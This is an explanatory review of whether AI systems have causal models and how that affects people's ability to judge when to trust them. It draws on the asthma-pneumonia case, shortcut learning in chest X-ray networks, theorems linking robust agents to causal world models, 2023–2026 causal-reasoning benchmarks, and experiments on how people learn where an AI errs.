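Telling the model which treatment each patient received might not help either. Suppose that doctors at another hospital keep only the mildest tenth of their asthma cases on the ward, and 6% of those patients die, but 25% would die if the hospital sent every patient with asthma there. The hospital's data would then give P(death | asthma, ward) as 6%. A randomised trial would measure the 25% figure, but Caruana (2017), in slides for a talk, observes that collecting such data would be unethical.

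Counterfactual questions require still more information. Suppose the family of a woman with asthma who survived intensive care want to know whether she would have died on the ward. The two death rates are not enough to answer this. If all five patients who died in intensive care would also have died on the ward, then intensive care saved 20 of the 95 survivors, or 21%. If all five would have lived on the ward, it saved 25 of the 95, or 26%. Deciding whom to admit requires only the interventional figure.

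*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) objects to blaming machine learning for the asthma error. It argues that the model predicted deaths under usual hospital care, and that people then used it to predict what would happen if they sent the patient home, a causal question it was not designed to answer. Caruana (2022) likewise calls the model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. An insurer forecasting deaths under existing care should trust the 5%, but a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient should not. General trust in the model, however well calibrated, would not distinguish these two uses.

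The case illustrates a hazard but does not document harm. The researchers noticed the problem and chose a more transparent logistic regression model instead. They noticed it because one of their models expressed what it had learned as readable rules. Caruana inferred that the neural network had "probably" learned the same pattern, and wondered what other bad patterns the readable model had missed.

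### Shortcuts and distribution shift

In the invented hospital, using the model changed the treatment that patients received. Conditions also change when a system moves somewhere new. A difference between the conditions in which a system was trained and those in which people use it is a distribution shift. Shift is especially dangerous for a system that relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data without causing it and stops predicting it when conditions change. (A shadow on an X-ray does not cause pneumonia either, but pneumonia causes the shadow, and it does so in every hospital.)

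Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, looked for shortcuts in networks that detect pneumonia. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by the probability that a network ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it, so guessing scores 0.5. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images scored 0.931 on new images from those two institutions and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

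Part of the higher score came from recognising the hospital. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones. About nine in ten positive images were from Mount Sinai, and about eight in ten negative ones were from NIH. A rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient scores 0.861. When Zech and colleagues tested the network on each hospital's images separately, where recognising the hospital is little help, it scored 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH.

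A network that the researchers trained to tell the hospitals apart from the images alone identified more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images correctly. This showed only that the images contained that information, so the researchers then tested whether networks detecting pneumonia would use it. They assembled training sets in which 5% of patients had pneumonia overall and varied only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on images from those hospitals and 0.641 on images from Indiana. The network did better in internal tests and worse elsewhere when the hospital was a stronger predictor of pneumonia in the training data.

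This experiment is good evidence for the mechanism, but it measures the size of the loss less precisely because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia. The loss also did not occur in every case, since networks trained only at NIH or only at Mount Sinai did about as well in Indiana as at the site where they were trained.

Developers who know of a shortcut can sometimes remove it. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a classifier trained to ignore the direction from which the X-ray was taken. This training improved its predictions at outside hospitals. The developers supplied the causal knowledge by recognising that the direction should not influence the diagnosis.

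### What an agent must learn in order to adapt

Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind proved that a network cannot cope with every shift in a wide enough set without causal knowledge.

Their agent observes some features of its environment, makes one decision and receives a score. A shift is an intervention on the environment, and the agent knows which shift has occurred but cannot retrain. Its regret is how far its expected score falls below the best achievable one. If the agent's regret is at most δ under every shift in a large class, an observer can use its decisions to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects the score. For small δ, the errors in this model grow in proportion to δ, and if the agent always decides optimally, the model has no errors.

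An invented example illustrates the proof. An aid chooses between a long runway, which always delays an aircraft by three minutes, and a short one, which delays it by ten if braking is poor. It should choose the long runway when the probability of poor braking exceeds 30%. An observer tells the aid that ground crew will soak the short runway with probability *q* and dry it otherwise, and that braking is never poor on a dry runway. As the observer gradually raises *q*, the aid switches to the long runway at *q* = 0.5. If the aid chooses optimally, 0.5 × P(poor braking | do(wet)) must equal 0.3, so the probability of poor braking on a soaked runway is 60%.

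The observer then says that someone will switch on the "wet runway" warning light by hand. An optimal aid keeps its choice, which shows the observer that the light does not cause poor braking. An aid that had learned only that the light and poor braking go together would change its choice and lose time.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The agent does well under every intervention of a simple kind on every variable in the environment, and under random mixtures of these interventions.
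- The agent's decision does not alter the parts of the environment that affect its score.
- The best decision depends on the environment's probabilities, so that adapting is not trivial.
- The environment is not one of the rare, finely balanced ones in which a cause makes no difference to the expected score.

The 2024 theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect its environment. Reading an X-ray meets this assumption because it does not alter the disease. Hospital admission violates it by changing the patient's chance of dying, so the theorem does not cover the dangerous use of the model in the asthma case, which is deciding whom to admit. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, have since proved a version for agents whose actions affect their environment.

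An agent that lacks an approximate causal model must therefore do badly under at least one shift in the class. But the theorem does not specify which shift or how common it is. A hospital that keeps the same scanners, patients and admission policy may never encounter it. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent able to handle a narrower set of shifts needs only part of the causal model. The theorem does not imply that a given AI will fail in a given deployment. An AI with a causal model may also fail, because its model may be wrong for the place where people use it.

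### Extensions and criticism

Low regret under every shift is a lot to ask of a real system, and later work has relaxed this kind of requirement, mostly for agents that have to achieve many different goals in one environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that if an agent succeeds at goals with up to *n* steps, failing at most a fraction δ more often than the best possible agent, its choices determine every transition probability *P* in its environment to within

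√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an agent that handles 51-step goals perfectly, this margin of error is 10 percentage points when *P* is 50% and 2 points when *P* is 1%, so the result does not rule out that the agent treats a one-in-a-hundred event as impossible. Richens and colleagues point out that only agents that are optimal or pursue very long goals need to learn such rare transitions. Users will also have seen few of these events. Richens and colleagues also proved that agents that pursue only the immediate result of their next action need no knowledge of the probabilities.

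They also found that coping with new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than coping with new goals. An AI that handles a wide range of tasks may therefore still fail when its surroundings change, so that range is weak evidence of whether it will be reliable in a given situation.

Other extensions concern average performance. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) derived similar results for agents that do well on average over a set of tests and whose choices are partly random. For agents that can see the full state of the environment, he showed that low average regret implies approximate knowledge of what their actions will do, but not of counterfactuals. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) derives a partial model of the world from average competence over a fixed set of tasks. These versions describe real systems better, but an agent can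 succeed on average and still fail completely on a few cases, which may be the ones that matter to a user. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this type can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its tests never require.

The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* praises the 2024 theorem but makes two criticisms. One is that the theorem's agent learns directly which intervention has happened, whereas real agents have to find out through their senses. Richens and Everitt had anticipated this. They argued that adapting to a known shift is easier than adapting to an unknown one, so any knowledge needed for the easier task is also needed for the harder one. The theorem therefore survives the objection, but an AI with a perfect causal model will still get the landing wrong if it fails to notice the fog.

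The other criticism is that "world model" suggests a component inside the agent that it consults, while the proof covers only what an observer could reconstruct from the agent's behaviour. Richens and colleagues accept the same limit on their own result. Someone deciding whether to rely on an output can largely ignore this limit, because reliability depends on how the system behaves. It matters more to a designer who hopes to display the AI's causal model on a screen, since the AI may have no such component.

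### From missing causal models to misplaced trust

The argument that missing causal models make situational trust hard to calibrate has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A system without an approximate causal model does badly under some shifts. (Proved, under the assumptions above.)
2. Its past accuracy does not reveal which shifts these are. (Proved, for records from a single set of conditions.)
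3. The cue that the system relies on may be invisible to its user. (Empirical.)
4. People expect errors where someone who reasons about causes would make them. (Empirical.)
5. So people will trust the system too much in some situations and too little in others. (An inference from the premises.)

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In the conditions observed so far, treatment A works for 40% of patients and treatment B for 60%. The AI is about to advise patients who also take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. The paper constructs two models that the AI might have learned, both of which fit every observation. Under the first, B will work for 80% of the new patients and A for 20%, so the AI will choose B. Under the second, A will work for 80% and B for 40%,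 so it will choose A. Nobody can tell from the AI's past record which model it has learned.

Oddly for the argument, this AI does have a causal model, so the proof shows that having one is not enough to make an AI predictable. The user also needs a correct causal model of their own and grounds for thinking that the AI's model is correct. A user with both can predict the AI's choices by working out the right answer, though they may then need the AI less.

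There is strong evidence that cues in X-rays can go unnoticed. Within Mount Sinai, a network separated images taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with inverted colours and distinctive text. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they examined images by hand. Covering one telltale mark would not have been enough to disguise the hospital either. In a sample of NIH images, an average of about 36 of the 49 regions in an image were each enough to identify it. A doctor may still know that the hospital has bought a new scanner, and can be wary for that reason without knowing what the network responds to.

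There is less support for the premise about people's expectations. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* cites work suggesting that users form their own, often wrong, picture of what an AI can do, but this doesn't show that they are wrong in the direction the premise claims. Hattab (2026), in *Human Agency, Causality, and the Human Computer Interface in High-Stakes Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people who ask why an AI gave an answer nearly always want a cause, while popular explanation methods show which features the model associated with its output. That is a position paper with no experiment of its own. The premise is still plausible. A radiologist would expect an AI to make mistakes on blurred images or early disease, but probably wouldn't expect a metal marker missing from the corner to cause a mistake on a clear image of an obvious case.

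If the premise is true, people's caution could do harm. In the earlier example of ordinary and unusual cases, always relying on the AI led to correct decisions 91.0% of the time. Someone whose suspicions are unrelated to the AI's real weaknesses, and who takes over in a fifth of each kind of case, is correct 89.7% of the time.

Even if the AI lacks a causal model, this will make no difference to people who never encounter a harmful shift. Language models' test scores are only indirect evidence of whether they have such a model.

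### Mapping reliability by testing

Someone could accept all this and reply that nobody needs a causal model to learn where a system works. Engineers can test the landing aid in clear weather and in fog, and tell the pilots how often it is right in each, even if the aid has no causal model of fog and the engineers don't know how it works.

This reply is right for many systems. Richens and Everitt mention AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures accurately, although researchers found that it had not improved understanding of the underlying biochemistry. Protein chemistry does not change when people start using the predictions, whereas admission practices can. A hospital could run an X-ray network on its own patients for some months before acting on the results. If it samples those patients at random and checks the diagnoses independently, it will learn how accurate the network is there,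 whatever the network relies on. That measurement will hold for as long as conditions stay the same.

The pilots can use the map only if they can recognise the condition they are in. Similarly, a doctor who cannot tell which scanner took an image cannot use separate accuracy figures for each type of scanner. The engineers also need enough cases in each condition. With 100 cases, an accuracy of 65% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, so testing 100 cases of each would take more than 100,000 tests. The engineers can run far fewer tests if most conditions have no effect on the aid or act independently, but they would need a reason to believe this is true.

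An observer can sometimes extrapolate a little beyond the tested conditions. Bellot and colleagues worked out when an observer can rule out a choice under a new intervention, assuming that the AI correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in familiar conditions and chooses the best one. In the medical example, the observer starts with the share of patients on treatment B who did well and already had the blood pressure that the new drug enforces. The observer then adds the share of patients on treatment A who had that blood pressure and did badly. If the total exceeds 100%, the AI will not choose A. Here the total is 60% (40% plus 20%), so the observer can't rule out A. The total can exceed 100% only if more than half of patients already had that blood pressure, so the new situation has to resemble the old one.

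Testing also has to measure the result of the decision that people will make. More records from the hospital in the asthma example would still confirm the 5%, because its doctors would keep sending those patients to intensive care.

Zech and colleagues recommend testing on images from a varied collection of hospitals, which would expose a network that relies on recognising the hospital. But they also describe a shortcut that such a test could miss. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so many images of collapsed lungs show a drain. A network may learn to look for the drain and miss patients who do not have one yet. Hospitals everywhere use drains, so adding more hospitals would not necessarily reveal the problem. The testers would have to score untreated patients separately, and they would think to do this only if they knew why the drains were in the images.

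## How well current AI systems reason about causes

Endsley took the claim that machine learning systems have no model of causation from a 2018 book, and it is the part of the argument most likely to be out of date. Researchers have since tested language models on causal questions in many forms. In tests from late 2026, the best systems do some causal tasks almost perfectly but fail at others that look much the same, and a system that leads one test can rank near the bottom of another.

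### The dispute over recall

In 2023 Emre Kiciman and colleagues reported that language models scored highly on questions about which of two things causes the other, such as whether altitude affects temperature or temperature affects altitude. The model is given only the names of the two things, with no data, and the answer probably appears in its training text.

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) conjectured in *Causal Parrots* that language models get causal questions right by association alone, the lowest of Pearl's three levels. Text about the world is full of causal statements, and a model can learn which statements go with which questions. The paper's own tests suggested that the models of the time were weak even at reciting such statements.

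Recall is often good enough for a user. Someone who asks whether a common drug raises blood pressure doesn't care whether the model derived the answer or recalled it. Recall fails when nobody has written the answer down, as with a new drug or a hospital with unusual admission rules. If models only recalled answers, users could follow a fairly simple rule and rely on them for well-documented causes but not for new ones.

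Some evidence supports that rule. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) describes CausalProbe, a 2024 test with causal questions drawn from news that was not in the models' training data. Even the best models of the time did significantly worse on these questions. In *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2024) concluded that a model could probably solve many existing tests by retrieving knowledge of the subject.

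Attempts to measure memorisation directly have given mixed results. They mostly test whether models have memorised causal graphs, which are diagrams that show which variables directly affect which. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), the model Gemma 4 31B could list all 7 variables of one benchmark graph but only 9 of the 15 in another. *DMCD* (2026), which uses a language model to draft causal graphs from descriptions of variables, found no evidence that memorised graphs explained its results. Ruling out memorised graphs does not rule out memorised facts about individual causes, because a model that has never seen a particular graph may still have read that smoking causes bronchitis.

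### Two tests that try to exclude recall

Jin and colleagues published two tests in 2023 in which the answer follows from the information in the question. For the first, CLadder, they wrote a program that generates the items. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), each item combines a causal graph with a query. The program computes the correct answer and uses templates to turn the item into a short story with a yes-or-no question. The original set had about 10,000 items across Pearl's three levels, and some versions use nonsense words for the variables so that knowledge of the world doesn't help.

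In an invented item of this type, the severity of an illness affects whether doctors give a patient a certain drug and whether the patient recovers. The drug also affects recovery. Half of all patients have a severe case.

| | Recover without the drug | Recover with the drug | Share who get the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 80% | 90% | 20% |
| Severe cases | 30% | 40% | 80% |

Will giving patients the drug increase their chance of recovery?

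Comparing patients who got the drug with those who did not wrongly makes the drug look harmful, because doctors give it mainly to patients with severe cases. Four in five treated patients have severe cases, so their recovery rate is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50%. Four in five untreated patients have mild cases, so their recovery rate is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%.

The graph shows that severity influences both treatment and recovery, so the solver has to work out each recovery rate for the whole mix of patients. If everyone got the drug, 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65% would recover. If nobody did, 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55% would. The answer is yes, because the drug raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points.

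The second test, Corr2Cause, removes the story and the numbers as well. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023) presents more than 200,000 items that test whether a model can tell when it is valid to infer causation from correlation. As an invented example, suppose a closed system has three variables, A, B and C, and that A and B each correlate with C but not with each other. Under the usual assumption that separate influences do not cancel out, the only arrangement that fits is one in which A and B each cause C, so it is valid to infer that A causes C. Given only that A correlates with C, the inference would be invalid, because C might cause A.

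Models from 2023 did little better than chance on Corr2Cause. According to *Brain in a Vat* (2023), further training on examples helped, but the models failed again when researchers used variable names or phrasing unlike those in the examples.

### What a high CLadder score shows

Scores on CLadder have risen a long way since the first models, which did slightly better than a coin toss. *CRAwDAD* (2025) reports 92.0% for DeepSeek-R1, 89.0% for OpenAI's o1 and 92.2% for its o3-mini on a sample of 100 items. All three are reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new items and found that current reasoning models regularly score above 90%, but they think the models are most likely using shortcuts.

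Many CLadder items about the effect of an action allow one of these shortcuts because they give the outcome rate without the action first and the rate with it second. In the drug item, a system could compare 80% with 90%, check that the question uses "increase" rather than "decrease", and correctly answer yes without using the graph or the other five probabilities. Clarke and colleagues found that this rule sorts items of this type almost perfectly.

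Simple programs can learn such patterns. A random forest, a standard statistical classifier, reached 87% on average using only superficial features of the text. Four openly available language models started between 52% and 64%, and all passed 80% after training on 2,000 CLadder examples. The small models improved about as fast as the large ones. CLadder data has been public since 2023, so developers may well have included it in the training text of newer models.

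Clarke and colleagues also deleted parts of the questions. Removing the background and the causal graph lowered five leading models' scores by 0.6 to 4.2 points. When one or more essential probabilities were missing, the models should have had to guess, but they still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. In one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" changed GPT-5.2 from always right to almost always wrong.

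These results are good evidence that a high CLadder score does not establish formal causal reasoning, but weaker evidence about what the models are doing instead. Nobody outside the companies can check what was in the training data. A model without the graph could still guess it from the variable names, as most people would guess that severity affects recovery. Deleting the probabilities also hurt performance more than deleting the graph, so the models made some use of the numbers.

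On CounterBench, a set of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names, the leading models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, which is chance level. A random forest trained only on CLadder's surface features scored 79.1%. If the language models had learned the same shortcuts as the random forest, they should have done well too. They may have learned other shortcuts that do not transfer, or they may lose track of a counterfactual when its variables have no familiar meaning. Either way, a user should not assume that a model that answers counterfactuals in familiar terms correctly will also succeed on unfamiliar ones.

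### New problems with data to analyse

CLadder also gives the model every fact it needs. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that people making decisions usually have to judge whether their evidence supports a causal conclusion at all. The test in *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) includes this judgement. A program invents a causal system, writes a story about it and generates a table of imperfect data, which the AI analyses by writing code. Because the program can produce new tests, a model cannot have memorised the answers, though it could in principle learn patterns in how the program generates them, as with CLadder.

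All twelve systems tested worked out the causal graph from the story almost without error. The story describes what affects what, so this tests reading more than discovery. The systems differed much more in how well they judged whether a question had an answer.

In one of the stories, farmers receive a subsidy for irrigation. The permeability of the soil, which nobody has measured, affects both whether a farmer irrigates and how much soil the field loses. A simple comparison of irrigated and dry fields therefore mixes the effect of irrigation with the effect of the soil. Because the subsidy changes irrigation without otherwise affecting erosion, it can reveal what irrigation does, but only on farms where the subsidy changes the decision, and those farms may not be typical. Calculating the average effect across all farms requires further assumptions. The most common reasoning error was claiming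 an effect that the graph does not support, usually by relying on something like the subsidy.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made such decisions best. On an exam that resembled real datasets, it gave the right response to 96.1% of the questions that had a definite right answer, compared with 78.7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 72.8% for GLM 5.3. On a harder exam, it scored 90.4% but ranked only fourth overall because it was poor at stating how uncertain its estimates were.

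All the systems gave ranges that should have contained the true effect 95% of the time but did so less often. In three-quarters of the misses, the estimate was sound but the range was too narrow. Leban and colleagues also found that systems which answered nearly every answerable question correctly abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones. When such a system did answer, users would see a competent-looking analysis whether or not the question was answerable.

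Some systems also answered the same question inconsistently. GLM 5.3 gave the right response at least once in three attempts on 82.4% of the questions, but in all three attempts on only 64.7%. The figures for GPT-6 Astra were 100% and 94.1%. One good answer from GPT-6 Astra is therefore better evidence that it will answer the same question well again than one good answer from GLM 5.3.

Predicting the effect of an intervention from general knowledge is a different skill, and a model can seem good at it when it is not. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) examines simulated participants in experiments, including a study of 11 ways to influence attitudes to climate change. It measures how well models predict individual answers separately from how well they predict the difference a message makes. Suppose a message raises support for a policy from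 60 to 63 on a 100-point scale. A model that predicts 60 for everybody is off by only three points in the treated group, but it has missed the whole effect.

### Finding the fault in a system

People often want an AI to use causal knowledge in a task, not just answer questions about it. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tests both. In the question test, an AI gathers data from a simulated world and then answers causal questions or chooses an action within set limits. In the repair test, the output of a simulated facility, such as a greenhouse or data centre, has dropped, and the AI has 15 experiments to find out which of about 25 controls will restore it. The designers gave the controls realistic names but assigned their causal roles at random, so general knowledge is an unreliable guide.

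A repair counts as a success if it achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement and the AI explains the cause correctly. The range in the last column of the table comes from running each model with three designs of agent, the software that lets the model request data and run analyses.

| Model | Successful repairs | Accuracy on main causal questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 43% | 41–77% |
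| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32% | 47–77% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 17% | 83–94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under 4% | 79–90% |

The models' ranking on repairs is almost the reverse of their ranking on causal questions, so a buyer who chose a model for its answers would have chosen a poor one for repairs. The question test allowed only four turns, and the GPT-6 models did far worse with one agent design than with another, so their low scores may reflect the software as much as their causal reasoning. Gemini's failure at repairs is harder to attribute to the test setup. It tested a relevant control by itself in 57% of its attempts but ran a working combination of settings in only 6%.

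On simpler questions, such as whether one variable affects another, nine of the 17 models scored at least 96% with at least one agent design. Many current systems can therefore predict the result of an intervention when they are given the question and can run the experiment, but deciding what to test is harder for them.

In 94% of its attempts, GPT-6 Astra tested a control that mattered, but it found a working repair in only half of all attempts. The failed attempts usually lacked a second control or the right dose. Across all the models, only 55% of the working repairs came with a correct account of the cause. A short script ranked the controls by their correlation with the output and then tried them. It restored the output in 51% of cases, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra, so experiments can make up for a lot of missing causal insight.

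Success depended heavily on the kind of fault. GPT-6 Astra restored the output in 83% of cases where the hidden cause could be reached through one setting, but in only 6% of cases with two independent causes, where no model did better. These percentages are rough because they come from six simulated plants of each kind, with three attempts at each.

Some older weaknesses are now less widespread among models. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) reviews experiments in which language models had to discover which objects switch on a machine. The models reliably learned rules in which either of two objects was enough, but failed when the machine needed both. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) found that adults do well on the second kind of rule if they can choose their own tests. In the repair test, GPT-6 Astra fixed 61% of the plants in which two controls work mainly in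 combination, while Claude Opus 5.5 fixed 3% on a larger set. Leading products from the same year can therefore differ greatly on this skill, and their users are unlikely to have heard of it.

### Learning by acting: ARC-AGI-3

In the repair test, the AI is still told what is wrong and which controls it has. It gets much less help in ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player can press a few keys or select a cell, but receives no instructions and has to discover the rules and the aim. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them had completed.

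The score measures how efficiently a player learns. For each completed level, the foundation divides a human benchmark for the number of actions by the number the AI used, then squares the result. If the human benchmark is 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 gets 25% for the level, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. A low score can therefore mean that the AI failed or that it took many actions to succeed.

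When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and keeps its records. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning from one turn to the next and compresses long histories.

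Only the first figure can fairly be compared with those of models tested in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, had compared the 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much memory mattered for GPT-5.6 Sol. Chen and colleagues saw a smaller effect of the same kind in their repair test, where giving GPT-6 Astra the full history of its experiments raised its success rate from 41% to 56%. How well a system learns from its own actions depends partly on settings that most users never see.

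Even the lower score would have been hard to imagine in March. It is some evidence of causal learning, because a system can only play efficiently if it predicts what its actions will do. The ARC Prize Foundation calls causal modelling a "prerequisite" for the games. It also observed GPT-6 Astra writing down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as compact logical rules.

The evidence is indirect, however, because the games leave out much of what makes causal reasoning difficult elsewhere. Nothing in a game changes except in response to the player, so every move is an experiment. The player never has to work out from someone else's records whether a drug helped when doctors gave it mainly to the sickest patients. The score also combines causal learning with exploration, planning and guessing the aim of the game, and it does not measure whether the player understands the rules correctly. *CausaLab*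 (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures these things separately and reports that agents tend to stop investigating too early. The 55 games also do not amount to the wide class of shifts under which Richens and Everitt could infer a causal model from good decisions.

Practice on similar puzzles is another possible explanation. The foundation believes that developers' models had in effect trained, intentionally or not, on many puzzles like those in its two earlier tests. It made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 differ from the public ones so that such practice would help less.

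### Whether uneven competence makes trust harder

Researchers call this pattern of strengths and weaknesses jagged. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a system can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if people cannot tell where it is reliable. It cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that seemed similar.

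In a hypothetical example, a person answers 75% of causal questions correctly. A weak AI system is right 55% of the time on every kind of question, so the person should ignore it and has no need to judge each question separately. A stronger but uneven system is right 95% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest. Always relying on it gives 84% accuracy, while relying on it only where it is strong and answering the rest alone gives 91%. Situational trust therefore adds seven points with the stronger system, though it added nothing with the weak one. A person who cannot tell which questions the stronger system handles well still gains nine points over working alone by always relying on it.

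Whether people can learn to tell the cases an AI handles well from those it handles poorly depends on what the difficult cases look like to the user. The repair test is discouraging because a plant with one hidden cause and a plant with two both show a drop in output. GPT-6 Astra does well when there is one cause and very poorly when there are two, but working out how many there are is part of the job the operator wanted the AI to do.

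Questioning the AI may not help much either. *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) lists dropping a correct judgement under pressure among the failures that average accuracy hides. An AI that changes its answer when a user objects may be responding more to the objection than to the evidence.

However, the weakness of earlier systems was seldom obvious to their users. A 2023 chatbot that scored close to chance on Corr2Cause still wrote confident, fluent explanations. Its users could have applied the simpler rule, but many had no way of knowing they needed it.

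The unevenness may also have a pattern that users can learn. The ARC-AGI-3 paper objects to the word "jagged" and says that reasoning models do well where they know enough about a subject and where their answers could be checked exactly during training. A user might therefore guess that an AI will be better at debugging code than at explaining a fall in school attendance. GPT-6 Astra's later success in unfamiliar games suggests that this account is too simple for the newest systems, though it may still describe most products in use.

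What the AI did can be a better guide to when to rely on it than the type of problem. In the repair test, models that had run a working repair went on to recommend it 95% of the time. An engineer who can see the log might therefore give more weight to a recommendation that the AI has tried with good results than to one it has only argued for. The engineer doesn't need a theory of where the AI is weak to do this, but somebody does need to measure the right thing. In some of the simulated plants, one control improves the reported output without changing the true output, so an engineer watching the reported figure would wrongly conclude that the repair had worked.

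## Experiments on whether people adjust their reliance to the situation

Experiments can measure how well people adjust their reliance on an AI that is reliable only in some situations. The experimenter knows where the AI is right and records whether people follow it more often there than where it is wrong.

### Telling people where a system is unreliable

The most direct way to help operators is to tell them when a system is less reliable. Well before modern machine learning, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, studied how context-dependent reliability in automation affects where operators look and whether they detect failures.

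Knowing how reliable an aid is can change how much people rely on it. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 2008 defence study of a combat identification aid, in which people who knew how reliable the aid was trusted it and relied on it more than people who did not. But in a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke, information about reliability had little effect on people's willingness to take advice.

But people cannot tell from an overall reliability figure which cases to rely on a system for. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes telling users how the AI performs on particular subgroups of cases. The AI's developers would have to discover those subgroups by testing. Where they have not, users have to learn from the AI's mistakes.

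### Learning where an AI errs

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) built a game, described in *Beyond Accuracy*, to test how well people learn when to rely on an AI. Objects of different shapes, sizes and colours pass along an assembly line, and the player decides whether each one is defective. A simulated AI called Marvin makes a recommendation, which the player can accept or bypass by pressing a button that gives the right answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one costs 16 cents, and pressing the button earns nothing. Accepting therefore makes money on average only when Marvin is more than 80% likely to be right.

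The game decided at random what made an object defective, so players could not get better at the task itself and could only learn where Marvin went wrong. The researchers hired 25 workers for each version of the game through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Because Marvin was a simulation whose errors the researchers chose, the results have not dated as tests of 2019 models have.

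In the simplest version, Marvin was wrong about every object that fitted a rule, such as being both small and round, and right about all the others. Players came closer to the best possible score as they played. One player learned the rule piecemeal, first overruling Marvin on small red circles and then, after losing money on small blue ones, overruling it on those too. After another mistake on a small red circle, the player finally treated all small circles alike. Most of the wrong decisions came before about round 45.

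Players did worse when the errors followed two rules instead of one (red squares and small circles, for example), and also when the objects had more features to keep track of.

Players still improved when Marvin's errors were partly random, as long as it erred only on objects that fitted the rule. In one version, Marvin was wrong about 70% of the objects that fitted the rule and none of the others, and the share of players who made the best choice rose towards 100%. In another version, Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that did not. Players barely improved, and the share making the best choice stayed near half.

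The payoffs may explain part of that failure. If Marvin is wrong about 15% of the objects outside the rule, accepting its advice on them earns an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents if it makes no errors there. Someone who had worked out the rule might still have pressed the button every time, because an average gain of 1 cent was not worth the risk of losing 16.

Bansal and colleagues discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of the workers to remove people who were not trying. They probably also removed some who had tried and failed, so the results describe fairly successful learners.

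### Why errors from shortcuts can be hard to learn

The game suggests that people could learn to anticipate the errors an AI makes by relying on a shortcut if they can see the cue it uses. Suppose an X-ray aid is wrong about every image from a hospital's new scanner and right about every other image. A doctor who sees the scanner's name on each image has to learn a rule even simpler than the one about Marvin's small circles.

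Now suppose that the doctor knows which department each image came from but not which scanner took it. The new scanner took 85% of the ward images and 15% of the emergency department images, so the doctor will find that the aid is wrong about the same proportions of each department's images. Marvin's players failed to learn this pattern. The aid makes the same errors as before, but the doctor no longer has the information needed to predict them.

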